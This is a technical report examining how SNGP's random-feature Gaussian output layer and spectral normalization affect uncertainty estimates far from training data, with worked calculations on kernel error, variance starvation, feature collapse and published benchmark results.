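This σ was probably not the kernel's amplitude during training, though. If it were, the feature vector would have a length of about 0.001, and a logit of 4 would require output weights with a norm of 4,000. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, which was 10⁻⁴ here, so even a million steps in the same direction would give 1,024 weights a norm of only about 3,200. The reported number is more plausibly the factor λ, applied after training. With λ = 0.001 and σ² = 1, the divisor is still at most 1.001, so the variance would also have little effect in this case (this report's calculation).

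### Learning the output scale together with the network

Another option is to learn σ² from the training data, as deep kernel learning does. It feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process and trains the network and the kernel together to maximise the marginal likelihood. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) showed that this joint training can overfit worse than ordinary training.

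Their argument starts by writing the noise variance as s² = ŝ²σ². For N training points with observed values y, the log marginal likelihood is then, up to a constant,

−(N/2) log σ² − ½ log det(K̂ + ŝ²I) − (1/2σ²) yᵀ(K̂ + ŝ²I)⁻¹y

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives

σ² = (1/N) yᵀ(K̂ + ŝ²I)⁻¹y

With this value, the last term, which measures how well the model fits the data, equals −N/2 for any network, so training can improve only the first two terms. Ober and colleagues argue that σ² can be reduced only a little, so training mainly reduces the determinant. The determinant is small when the training points' features are highly correlated, and a flexible network can correlate them even where this is unhelpful.

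In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that the fitted σ² depends on y and on the kernel, so the term (N/2) log σ² still measures how well the model fits the data. They also point out that ordinary RBF Gaussian processes don't always learn very long length-scales and fit nearly straight lines, as they would if the determinant dominated.

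A calculation made for this report, with two training points and no noise, supports this objection. Let ρ be the correlation between the points. If both observed values are 1, training minimises ½ log((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)), which falls from 0 at ρ = 0 to −1.47 at ρ = 0.9. If the values are 1 and −1, the expression changes sign and rises to 1.47 at ρ = 0.9. Training therefore favours high correlation between points with similar values and low correlation between points with opposite values.

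The correction doesn't account for the overfitting that Ober and colleagues observed. On a one-dimensional problem with 200 points, the data-fit term settled near −100 in all five training runs, as the theory predicts. But the learned kernel assigned high correlations to almost all pairs of inputs, and the predictions were jagged and extrapolated wildly.

Ober and colleagues also jointly trained a pretrained network and a Gaussian process to estimate people's ages from photographs. When they raised the batch size from 100 to 200, which makes training less noisy, the training objective improved from 1.03 to 1.43, but the average log-likelihood on test images fell from −4.7 to −10.4 (standard errors 1.4 and 2.9). All figures are averages of three runs. They conclude that deep kernel learning works in practice largely because small batches limit this overfitting. Averaging over many settings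 of the network's weights also prevented overfitting on the one-dimensional problem.

This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to SNGP. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) describes SNGP as training the network only for the mean logits and obtaining the covariance afterwards, so the loss contains no determinant that correlated features could reduce. The theory of Ober and colleagues also applies directly only to regression, although they found similar overfitting in classifiers trained on a bound on the marginal likelihood. Cross-entropy training can still cause feature collapse, in which different inputs map to nearly the same features, even without a learned σ².

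SNGP's loss has a different problem if we make σ trainable (worked out here). Doubling σ and halving the output weights β cuts the penalty ½‖β‖² to a quarter but leaves every logit unchanged, so training can always lower the loss by increasing σ without changing the predictions. The marginal likelihood limits this growth through the term (N/2) log σ². SNGP's loss lacks that term, so σ has to be chosen another way, such as by using held-out data.

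## What a finite number of features does far from the data

The exact RBF kernel falls to zero with distance. SNGP replaces it with an average of D cosines, which keeps fluctuating around zero however far apart two inputs are. The standard deviation of these fluctuations is about σ²/√D, or 0.03σ² for D = 1,024. Far from the training data, even fluctuations this small can produce a confident logit and also lower the variance that should indicate the logit is unreliable.

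### The size of the kernel error

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, derived the variance of the approximate kernel. For the features SNGP uses, with σ² = 1 and two inputs a distance δ apart, it is

(1/D) · (1 + ½k(2δ) − k(δ)²)

The table, calculated here, gives the standard deviation for D = 1,024.

| Distance, in length-scales | Exact kernel | Typical error |
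|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.031 |

The approximation error barely changes with distance, while the kernel shrinks very fast. The two are equal when exp(−δ²/2ℓ²) = 1/√D, or δ = ℓ√(ln D), and beyond that distance the approximate kernel is mostly noise. The distance is 2.6 length-scales for 1,024 features and only 3.7 for a million (calculated here).

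Sutherland and Schneider also studied a variant that uses the sine and cosine of each frequency instead of a random phase. For the RBF kernel, its variance is never higher, and it has no error at zero distance. At large distances, its variance is also 1/D. They also proved bounds on the largest error over a region, which grow with the region's diameter divided by the length-scale, but these are too loose to help here. For the sine-cosine variant in one dimension, with D = 1,024 and a region ten length-scales wide, the bound on the expected largest error is about 37, although no error can exceed 2 (calculated for this report).

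Liu and colleagues saw the effect in a one-dimensional regression experiment. They trained an exact GP and a random-feature GP on points from two clusters and plotted the predictions from −12 to 12. The random-feature model followed the exact one closely except for "periodic artifacts", which they attribute to the periodic cosines. Their proof that SNGP's predictions approach equal class probabilities far from the data doesn't cover these artifacts, because it takes the limit of the exact RBF kernel.

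### Leftover logits

The logit at an input x is

m(x) = √(2σ²/D) Σ_j β_j cos(w_j · h(x) + b_j)

Moving h(x) by a distance r shifts the angle inside each cosine by a random amount with a standard deviation of r/ℓ radians. After a few length-scales, the angles behave like independent draws from 0 to 2π. The cosine of such an angle has mean 0 and variance ½, so the logit has mean 0 and variance

(2σ²/D) · ½ · Σ_j β_j² = σ²‖β‖²/D

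Its standard deviation is therefore σ‖β‖/√D (worked out here). The next table applies this and the mean-field formula to a two-class model with σ = 1, D = 1,024 and a posterior variance of 1.

| ‖β‖ | Standard deviation of the distant logit | Median confidence | Distant inputs with confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.54 | almost none |
| 32 | 1 | 0.64 | 1% |
| 160 | 5 | 0.95 | 60% |

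With ‖β‖ = 160, the model gives a confident answer about most distant inputs, and which class it picks is arbitrary.

The same calculation for two distant inputs shows the shape of the artifacts. If the large weights aren't concentrated on particular frequencies, the covariance between the two logits is about ‖β‖²/D times the kernel value for the distance between them. Far from the data, the fitted logit therefore varies like a random function from the GP prior, scaled by ‖β‖/√D, with ripples about as wide as the length-scale. The pattern is only loosely "periodic", since the frequencies are unrelated and it therefore doesn't repeat at any practical distance.

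How large does ‖β‖ get? Suppose the training examples form P tight groups, many length-scales apart, and the model fits a logit of +g or −g at each. With the penalty ½‖β‖², the weights are a sum of the groups' feature vectors, each multiplied by ±g/σ². If P is well below D, these vectors are nearly perpendicular and have squared length σ², so ‖β‖² is about Pg²/σ². The leftover logit then has standard deviation

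g√(P/D)

The output scale cancels, so the size of the leftover logits relative to the fitted ones depends only on the number of groups per feature (worked out here). In the earlier example of 100 cats and 100 dogs, there are two groups (P = 2) and the fitted logit is g = 3.36, which gives a leftover logit of about 0.15. Typical confidence at 100 length-scales from the data is therefore 0.53 instead of 0.50, a harmless difference. With 100 groups, the leftover logits are 31% as large as the fitted ones.

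Without the penalty, the weights can be larger than the data require, because gradient descent never changes the components of β that are orthogonal to every training example's feature vector. If the weights start as independent draws with variance 1, ‖β‖ is about 32 before training begins.

### Variance starvation

The posterior variance at a distant input follows from the same argument. Let Σ be the posterior covariance of β. At a distant input, the features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ²/D, so the expected value of φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) is

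(σ²/D) · tr Σ = σ² × (average eigenvalue of Σ)

The eigenvalues are the variances that remain along D perpendicular directions in the space of output weights. Before training, they all equal 1 and the variance is σ². Data that determine a direction precisely reduce its eigenvalue almost to zero. If the data determine 600 of 1,024 directions and give no information about the rest, the average eigenvalue is about 424/1,024, and the ceiling on the variance far from the data falls to about 0.41σ² (worked out here).

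In an exact GP, an observation reduces uncertainty only nearby. With a finite number of random Fourier features, each weight multiplies a cosine that extends over the whole feature space, so an observation that reduces uncertainty about the weights also reduces predictive uncertainty everywhere.

The kernel form of the variance gives the same answer. Each kernel value between a distant input and a training point is only about 0.03σ², but the variance formula adds up the squares of these values. With 600 precise and unrelated observations and σ² = 1, the sum is about 600 × 1/1,024 = 0.59, which leaves a variance of 0.41.

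Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) named this problem variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*. Bayesian optimization searches for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. It uses a model's uncertainty to decide where to look next, so false certainty can make it ignore promising regions. They approximated a one-dimensional GP with 1,000 random Fourier features and observed a function only between −10 and 0.5. With 100 observations, the confidence bounds were reasonable. With 1,000 they were worse, and with 5,000 the predicted variance was very small compared with the predicted mean. An exact GP fitted to the same 5,000 observations didn't have this problem.

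Their definition compares the scale of the variance with that of the mean, so it covers both a falling ceiling and a growing leftover prediction, and the plots don't separate the two. They conclude that starvation becomes serious once there are about as many observations as features, or more. This is a rough guide, because n observations determine at most n directions and may determine far fewer. For example, five thousand observations at a single point determine only one direction.

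Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, used 2,000 features in one dimension. The approximation was good with 4 observations, but with 1,000, predictions away from the data were visibly worse. They also compared random functions drawn from the approximate posterior with the exact posterior, starting from 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 features. The approximation tended to get worse as the ratio of observations to features rose, especially in higher dimensions, where test points lie further from the data. When they used the drawn functions for optimization, the method did well with many more features than observations, but with too few features it often did worse than simpler alternatives.

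Their experiments used a Matérn kernel, which is rougher than the RBF kernel and has more high frequencies. Data determine more directions under a rough kernel, so at the same length-scale an RBF layer would probably need more data before variance starvation set in. Both studies also use regression with precise observations, which provide much more information than class labels.

### Why confident classifiers starve less

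As explained earlier, confident training examples add little to the precision matrix Λ. This limits how far the variance can fall (worked out here). The eigenvalues of Λ add up to about D + nσ²p(1 − p) if every example has the same predicted probability p. The average of their inverses is at least the inverse of their average, so the expected variance far from the data is at least

σ² / (1 + nσ²p(1 − p)/D)

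For 50,000 training images, σ² = 1 and D = 1,024, this gives:

| Predicted probability on training images | Lowest possible variance far from the data |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 |

Starvation therefore barely affects a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly, even with 49 times more images than features. But this close fit also leaves the network's variance high on familiar inputs, as described earlier. Starvation can have a larger effect when the labels are noisy or the model stays unsure on the task.

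### Length-scale, features and amount of data

A shorter length-scale increases an exact GP's uncertainty away from the training data. It also makes the training inputs less similar under the kernel, so they constrain more directions in the finite feature space and leave fewer unconstrained.

Suppose the training inputs form 500 clusters, each at distance 1 from every other, which is possible in a feature space with enough dimensions. A new input is also at distance 1 from every cluster. We take σ² = 1 and enough examples in each cluster to give it an effective noise variance of s² = 0.1. For a classifier, that means 40 examples per cluster with p = 0.5, or about 1,000 with p = 0.99.

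A standard approximation for large random matrices says that D random features behave on average like an exact GP with noise variance s²/κ, whose posterior variance is then multiplied by κ. The factor κ solves

κ = 1 − (1/D) · tr[K(K + (s²/κ)I)⁻¹]

The trace counts the directions that the data determine, and a partly determined direction counts as a fraction. In this example, K has 1 on the diagonal and exp(−1/2ℓ²) everywhere else. The results below were calculated for this report.

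| Length-scale | Directions determined, D = 1,024 | Variance at new input, exact GP | D = 1,024 | D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 238 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 418 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 427 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.89 |

With 1,024 features, shortening the length-scale from 10 to 0.25 raises the variance, but at 0.25 the layer's variance is 42% lower than the exact GP's. At ℓ = 10, the layer closely approximates the exact GP, but the model is still overconfident because the exact GP also treats the new input as similar to the training data.

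In this example, with ℓ = 0.25 and 1,024 features, the variance is still much higher at the new input (0.58) than at a training cluster (0.09). With 5,000 unrelated clusters instead of 500, the layer loses almost all of its distance awareness. Its variance is then 0.020 at a training cluster and 0.025 far from all of them, compared with 0.09 and 1.00 for an exact GP.

### Remedies and their costs

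Using more features shrinks the leftover logits in proportion to 1/√D and the loss of variance roughly in proportion to 1/D. But going from 1,024 to 16,384 features divides the leftover logits by only 4, while the precision matrix grows from 4 megabytes to about 1 gigabyte in single precision and inverting it takes 4,096 times as many operations (calculated here). Wang and colleagues add that the number of features needed generally grows with the number of observations, so no fixed number is enough for every dataset.

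Orthogonal random features use perpendicular frequency vectors instead of independent ones, which lowers the kernel error. Liu and colleagues tried them in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. One possible reason is that the ceiling depends only on the average eigenvalue of Σ and on the features being uncorrelated far from the data. Perpendicular frequencies don't change the number of weights, and they barely change the number of directions the data determine.

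A stronger penalty on β removes weights that aren't needed to fit the data, which helps if training started with large weights. Once those are gone, it helps less because the leftover logits in the formula g√(P/D) are a fixed fraction of the fitted ones. A stronger penalty then shrinks both, which also makes the model less confident about familiar inputs. Dividing the prior variance of β by 4 is equivalent to dividing σ² by 4, so it also lowers the maximum variance (worked out here).

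Using inducing points is a more fundamental change. These are a few representative inputs that summarise the training data, and the model uses exact kernel values between them and a new input, which do fall to zero with distance. For m points and n training examples, training on the full dataset takes time proportional to nm², which is practical when m is small. However, Wang and colleagues note that such methods have mostly proved useful for low-dimensional inputs with redundant data. Inside a network, training would also have to update the points as the features change.

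Inducing points don't guarantee good behaviour far from the data either. In the one-dimensional experiment of Liu and colleagues, a variational GP's predictions depended on where its inducing points lay and didn't return to zero away from the data. Liu and colleagues caution that a more modern version might fix this.

Wilson and colleagues combine the two approaches by drawing a random function from the prior using Fourier features, then correcting it with exact kernel functions centred on the training or inducing points. The correction vanishes with distance, so samples far from the data return to the prior with its full variance. In their one-dimensional example, 1,000 features and 8 inducing points closely matched the exact GP. *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses the same method. A classifier using it would have to store the points and average over several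 sampled functions, and the method would need adapting to class labels.

Another correction adds back the variance that an approximation misses. For features built from representative points, *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (2019) adds k(x, x) − φ(x) · φ(x) to the posterior variance. These features shrink to zero far from the points, so the added term rises to σ². With random Fourier features, φ(x) · φ(x) is close to σ² everywhere, so the added term is close to zero and barely changes the variance (worked out here).

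Another option is to choose the frequencies deliberately. In a simple regression in *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016), 100 random features couldn't reproduce the exact GP, while 100 variational ones matched it to within numerical precision. The variational method requires the user to set the bounds of the region it covers, which is easier for a one-dimensional input than for hundreds of learned features.

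### Whether 1,024 features are enough

Liu and colleagues report that SNGP's performance is not very sensitive to D and that 512 to 2,048 features are enough in most cases. They used 2,048 for their language model and 1,024 elsewhere. As with the length-scale, they explain this by saying that the hidden layers adapt, and they give no results for other values.

The calculations above make the finding plausible for a task like CIFAR-10. If training gathers each of the ten classes into one tight group, the data determine only about ten directions. The ceiling is then 0.99σ², and the leftover logits are about a tenth of the fitted ones. Confident predictions on the training images reduce starvation further. Wang et al. and Wilson et al. studied the opposite case, with fixed inputs spread over a region and precise observations at each.

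This explanation depends on the hidden layers compressing the data, and spectral normalization is partly meant to limit that compression. A network that keeps more of the differences between its inputs spreads them over more directions, so it should need more features.

Few studies directly test the effect of D, the number of random features. In *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Lorsung (2021) varied D on a toy regression dataset with a gap in it, after transferring the learned features to new data. LUNA, a competing method, had a higher log-likelihood than SNGP at every D tested. But Lorsung points out that log-likelihood doesn't measure how well uncertainty identifies regions with little data, so the result is weak evidence about variance starvation.

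The finding is least certain for tasks with many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, nearly as many as SNGP has features. If each class formed a group far from the others, the data could determine most of the directions in feature space. Liu and colleagues' main ImageNet results cover accuracy, calibration and log-likelihood, but not the detection of unfamiliar images, where variance starvation would matter most.

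## Whether the hidden layers preserve distance

A random-feature output layer measures distance between features h(x), so it can detect an unfamiliar input only if the hidden layers map that input to features unlike those of the training data. If they map an unfamiliar input x\* to exactly the same features as a training example, the two inputs get identical cosines, logits and variance, whatever the length-scale ℓ, the output scale σ² and the number of features D. In the earlier example with one training point, x\* would get the training point's variance of 0.09, however far away it was in input space.

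### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith, Jesson and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, call this problem feature collapse and conclude that the feature extractor needs a constraint.

The two-moons dataset shows how hidden layers can fail to preserve distance. It consists of two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. A network can classify them using one number per input, such as the signed distance from the curved boundary between the crescents. Position along the boundary doesn't help, so training doesn't force the network to preserve it. A point far beyond the tip of a crescent can then have the same features as points inside the crescent.

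Liu and colleagues trained residual networks with 12 hidden layers on 500 points from each moon. With a random-feature output layer and no constraint on the hidden layers, uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the decision boundary. When they added spectral normalization, the uncertainty map looked much like that of an exact Gaussian process. In a similar test with a six-layer network, spectral normalization improved the features of a network with a dense output layer, but the network stayed confident far from the data. The evidence is pictures of toy problems, but it fits the idea that a model needs both a distance-aware output layer and constrained hidden layers.

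Liu and colleagues attribute collapse to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the logits grow. Training therefore stretches the features along the directions that separate the classes and gives the other directions little weight.

Even partial collapse can make the variance too low far from the training data. Suppose the features are h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.01x₂), with one training point at the origin, ℓ = 1, σ² = 1 and s² = 0.1 (worked out here). An input at (0, 30) has features only 0.3 from the training point's, so its variance is 0.17. If h preserved distance, the variance would be 1.00. Shortening ℓ to 0.1 restores the 1.00, but then an input at (0.3, 0) gets the same variance, although it is 100 times closer to the training point. A single length-scale can't correct for a network that shrinks one direction so much more than another.

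### The two-sided condition

The usual remedy is to require that feature distances stay within fixed multiples of input distances:

L₁ · d(x, x') ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x')

for all pairs of inputs, with 0 < L₁ < L₂. This is the bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound rules out complete collapse, since two different inputs can't share the same features. The upper bound prevents a small change, such as camera noise, from moving the features a long way.

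The condition implies (worked out here) that the RBF kernel value for two inputs a distance δ apart is between σ² exp(−L₂²δ²/2ℓ²) and σ² exp(−L₁²δ²/2ℓ²). In input space, the layer therefore behaves as if its length-scale were between ℓ/L₂ and ℓ/L₁, depending on the place and direction. If L₂ is many times larger than L₁, the condition does little to determine which inputs count as unfamiliar.

### Spectral normalization

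SNGP tries to satisfy the condition by limiting each weight matrix's spectral norm. This is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP uses power iteration. The method keeps a vector u from one step to the next and updates it by

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u = Wv / ‖Wv‖

The estimated norm is λ = uᵀWv. If λ is above the chosen bound c, SNGP replaces W with cW/λ. Otherwise it leaves W unchanged.

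For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and u starts with equal entries, the estimated norm is 2.86 after one iteration and 2.998 after two (calculated here). The true norm is 3. With c = 0.95, rescaling after one iteration leaves a true norm of 0.995, slightly above the bound. Liu and colleagues found one iteration per training step sufficient. The weights change little between steps, so the estimate can keep improving during training.

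Limiting the largest singular value gives only an upper bound. A matrix of zeros satisfies any limit c and maps every input to the same point. The lower bound comes from the residual connection. Suppose a block computes x + g(x), and g stretches distances by at most a factor α. By the triangle inequality,

(1 − α)‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − x' − g(x')‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x'‖

These factors multiply across a network with L − 1 such blocks, so L₁ = (1 − α)^(L−1) and L₂ = (1 + α)^(L−1). The guarantee requires the inputs and features to have the same dimension, and α must be below 1 for the lower bound to be positive. If g is one weight matrix followed by ReLU, α is at most the matrix's spectral norm.

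### How much distortion the guarantee allows

The bounds weaken quickly as α or the number of blocks grows. The table, calculated for this report, uses 12 blocks and ℓ = 2.

| α | L₁ | L₂ | Effective length-scale in input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 0.64 to 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 | 0.015 to 8,200 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 | 0.0009 to 2 × 10¹² |

With α = 0.9, the guarantee permits almost any distortion, and a network that meets the condition can in fact be almost insensitive to changes in some directions. For example, if every block adds the correction g(x₁, x₂) = (0.9x₁, −0.9x₂), which satisfies the condition, then 12 blocks stretch x₁ by a factor of about 2,200 and shrink x₂ by a factor of a trillion. Three blocks are enough to make the features 6,859 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Blocks with ReLU can do the same within any bounded region if their constant terms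 are large enough (this report's own derivation).

A small α would give a useful guarantee, but Liu and colleagues warn that a strict limit pushes each block towards copying its input, which reduces what the network can learn. They recommend the smallest c that preserves the original model's accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover the c = 6 they used for image networks, because a correction that can stretch distances sixfold can also cancel the block's input completely, as g(x) = −x does. They add that their version of spectral normalization doesn't precisely control the norm of a convolution, the main type of layer in image networks.

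Their models for other kinds of data don't meet the conditions either. The DNA model has c = 10 and no residual connections, so there would be no lower bound even with a small c. The language model is built on the pretrained network BERT, and its one constrained layer has no residual connection. Liu and colleagues left BERT's other layers unconstrained because they thought its pretraining already preserved distances well, and that more regularization might harm its predictions. The theorem's guarantee therefore can't explain any benefit in these experiments, although spectral normalization may still make collapse less likely.

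### What dimension reduction removes

Image classifiers usually have fewer features than pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which Liu and colleagues' network turns into 640 features. A linear map between these spaces would be unaffected by changes in at least 2,432 independent directions. A nonlinear network can't avoid the problem, because no continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 keeps all inputs distinct. L₁ is therefore zero over the whole input space, whatever c is. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible and probably undesirable, so they aim for approximate preservation.

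Approximate preservation can still work well for typical inputs. A suitably scaled random projection onto 640 dimensions changes the length of a fixed difference vector by only about 3% (calculated here). Some pairs of images would become identical, but a randomly chosen pair of photographs almost never would. However, a trained network isn't a random projection, and it may remove exactly the differences that would identify an unfamiliar class.

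In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) proved that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distance on the low-frequency part of an image, which contains gradual changes in brightness and colour rather than fine texture. In their experiments on natural images, this also held when the spectral norm bound was above 1, where their proof doesn't apply. This better explains how SNGP could work with c = 6 than the theorem for residual blocks does.

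A calculation done for this report shows how a network can lose high-frequency detail. Take a uniform grey image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 5.5. Adding a checkerboard pattern that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 moves it equally far. If a layer then averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, the brightened image is still 2.8 from the original, but the checkerboard image is identical to the original, so the output layer cannot detect the pattern. This loss is harmless if the pattern is noise, but it would matter if fine texture distinguished diseased tissue from healthy tissue.

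### Results with and without spectral normalization

Liu and colleagues tested a random-feature output layer with and without spectral normalization, averaging over 10 random seeds. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In CLINC, these are requests that a chatbot doesn't handle, and in the DNA task, they are sequences from bacteria that are not among the training classes.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Without | With | Change |
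|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.964 ± 0.006 | 0.960 ± 0.004 | −0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.902 ± 0.002 | 0.902 ± 0.003 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.835 ± 0.021 | 0.846 ± 0.019 | +0.011 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.797 ± 0.001 | 0.798 ± 0.001 | +0.001 |
| CLINC | Other requests | 0.941 ± 0.01 | 0.969 ± 0.01 | +0.028 |
| Bacterial DNA | Other bacteria | 0.654 ± 0.006 | 0.672 ± 0.011 | +0.018 |

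If the spreads are standard deviations over the seeds, the gains are clear for both CLINC (about 6 standard errors) and DNA (about 4.5). If they are standard errors, the gains are only 2.0 and 1.4 standard errors, so CLINC is borderline and DNA is unclear. On house numbers, neither change reaches 2 standard errors either way (calculated here).

The differences in the house-number results are small, but their direction is consistent for each training dataset. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison separately with dropout, ensembles and AugMix data augmentation. Spectral normalization lowered the AUROC in all three cases for CIFAR-10, by 0.002 to 0.007, and raised it in all three for CIFAR-100, by 0.010 to 0.015. It may therefore help slightly on CIFAR-100 and hurt slightly on CIFAR-10.

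The gains are largest for text and DNA, where the theorem for residual blocks is irrelevant. Spectral normalization also helped on these tasks when the output layer was dense. It raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.922 for CLINC and from 0.640 to 0.658 for DNA, almost the same gains as with random features. A dense layer doesn't measure distance from the training data, so much of the benefit may come from better features in general. For DNA, accuracy with a dense layer also rose from 84.4% to 85.6%, as we would expect from ordinary regularization.

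Another check is to measure distance in feature space directly with the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features with each class's average, adjusting for how much the features usually vary in each direction. If spectral normalization preserved more of the relevant distances, this score should improve. For the networks with random-feature layers, it fell from 0.767 to 0.742 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and rose from 0.559 to 0.576 in the reverse direction. For house numbers, the changes were small or within the spread. Liu and colleagues suspect that these networks preserve background features, which distort the score. If so, the networks are preserving distances that don't matter for the task.

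The effect on calibration again depends on the task. The ECE with a random-feature layer fell from 0.075 to 0.014 on CLINC, from 0.041 to 0.019 on DNA, and from 0.017 to 0.013 on ImageNet. It didn't change on CIFAR-10, and its drop from 0.034 to 0.030 on CIFAR-100 was within the spread.

Corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, are a harder test because the input is unfamiliar but the label is still valid. Spectral normalization barely changed the ECE on these images, from 0.100 to 0.099 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.059 to 0.060 for CIFAR-100. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested a range of methods that estimate uncertainty in a single pass through one network, on gradually increasing shifts in the data. The methods detected OOD inputs well but were poorly calibrated under the shifts.

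### The gradient penalty of DUQ

DUQ, the RBF network described earlier, adds a penalty to the loss to discourage feature collapse, instead of limiting the weights. The penalty grows as the size of the gradient of the summed kernel values with respect to the input moves above or below a target. When this gradient is too small, the output barely responds to changes in the input, as happens under feature collapse.

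This penalty gives a weaker guarantee than the two-sided condition, because the gradient of a single number has only one direction at each input. In an example worked out for this report, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of size 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty when the target is 1, even though it ignores x₂. The penalty also acts only at the inputs used in training.

Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with a random-feature output layer. For detecting house numbers, the AUROC was 0.939 ± 0.007 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.777 ± 0.026 for those trained on CIFAR-100. Both are lower than with no constraint (0.964 and 0.835). The ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.112, compared with 0.034 without the penalty. Liu and colleagues also report that the penalty can make the training of deep residual networks unstable and restricts the model too much on harder tasks. They developed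 a competing method and didn't test DUQ in its original form, so their results are weak evidence against DUQ.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* presents DUE, a model that constrains the feature extractor and uses inducing points rather than random features. The paper reports that DUE avoids feature collapse without pretraining and that, when trained on CIFAR-10, it was better at recognizing images of house numbers as unfamiliar than the other single-pass methods tested.

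### Preserving distance or ordinary regularization

Spectral normalization keeps weights small, so it might improve uncertainty estimates by reducing overfitting rather than by preserving distance. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations against each other in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*.

They needed data for which the right amount of uncertainty is known. They therefore kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and drew the target values from known distributions over functions. Once a training sample is fixed, such a distribution determines which functions are still plausible. The true epistemic uncertainty at an input is then the model's expected squared error over those functions:

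variance of the plausible functions + (model's prediction − their mean)²

This quantity is the epistemic part of what they call the posterior risk. If the plausible functions have a variance of 0.2 at some input and the model's prediction is 0.5 away from their mean, the quantity is 0.2 + 0.5² = 0.45. Ordinary posterior variance includes only the first term, so it can be low where the model is confidently wrong.

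The main benchmark had 312 tasks, which combined the 13 datasets with three distributions over functions, four noise patterns and two ways of covering the input space. Wizgall and colleagues ran each task with 10 seeds and scored 17 methods by the rank correlation between their uncertainty and the true value. A regression version of SNGP and a variational Gaussian process had the highest scores. SNGP's correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which has no spectral normalization. The two models also differ in their output layers and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

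To isolate it, the researchers trained eight other neural network methods in three versions:

- The plain version had no spectral normalization and used the benchmark's tuned settings.
- The spectrally normalized version had a bound c between 0.5 and 3.
- The control version had strong weight decay, a conventional penalty on large weights, at 100 to 1,000 times the usual strength.

They retuned the other settings for each of the two altered versions. They then ran every method on 195 problems, one for each combination of 13 datasets, three distributions over functions and five seeds. To measure distance preservation, they drew 20,000 pairs of inputs per problem, kept the closest quarter, and computed the rank correlation between input distance and feature distance.

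The table shows the change in correlation between estimated and true uncertainty, relative to the plain version. Spectral normalization raised the correlation for all eight methods, by 0.21 on average, while weight decay raised it by only 0.01.

| Method | Posterior risk, spectral norm. | Posterior risk, weight decay | Posterior variance, spectral norm. | Posterior variance, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
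| Laplace on the last layer | +0.103 | +0.049 | +0.077 | +0.033 |
| Laplace with a GP prior on functions | +0.108 | +0.046 | +0.092 | +0.041 |
| Second network that predicts errors | +0.108 | +0.020 | +0.258 | +0.023 |
| Evidential network | +0.109 | +0.023 | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| SWAG (samples weights around a training path) | −0.080 | −0.016 | −0.135 | −0.012 |
| Dropout | −0.006 | −0.020 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
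| Ensemble | +0.002 | −0.001 | −0.021 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | −0.026 | −0.035 | −0.065 | −0.060 |

The four methods that benefited compute their uncertainty from a single network's features. Ensembles and dropout measure disagreement between models, and preserving distance within each model didn't improve their estimates, while SWAG got clearly worse.

Weight decay achieved at most about half of spectral normalization's gains, but it wasn't a perfectly matched control. For the four methods that gained, spectral normalization cut the prediction error to between 38% and 48% of the plain version's, and weight decay to between 64% and 91%. Spectral normalization was therefore also the more effective regularizer, so part of its larger gain could come from better predictions.

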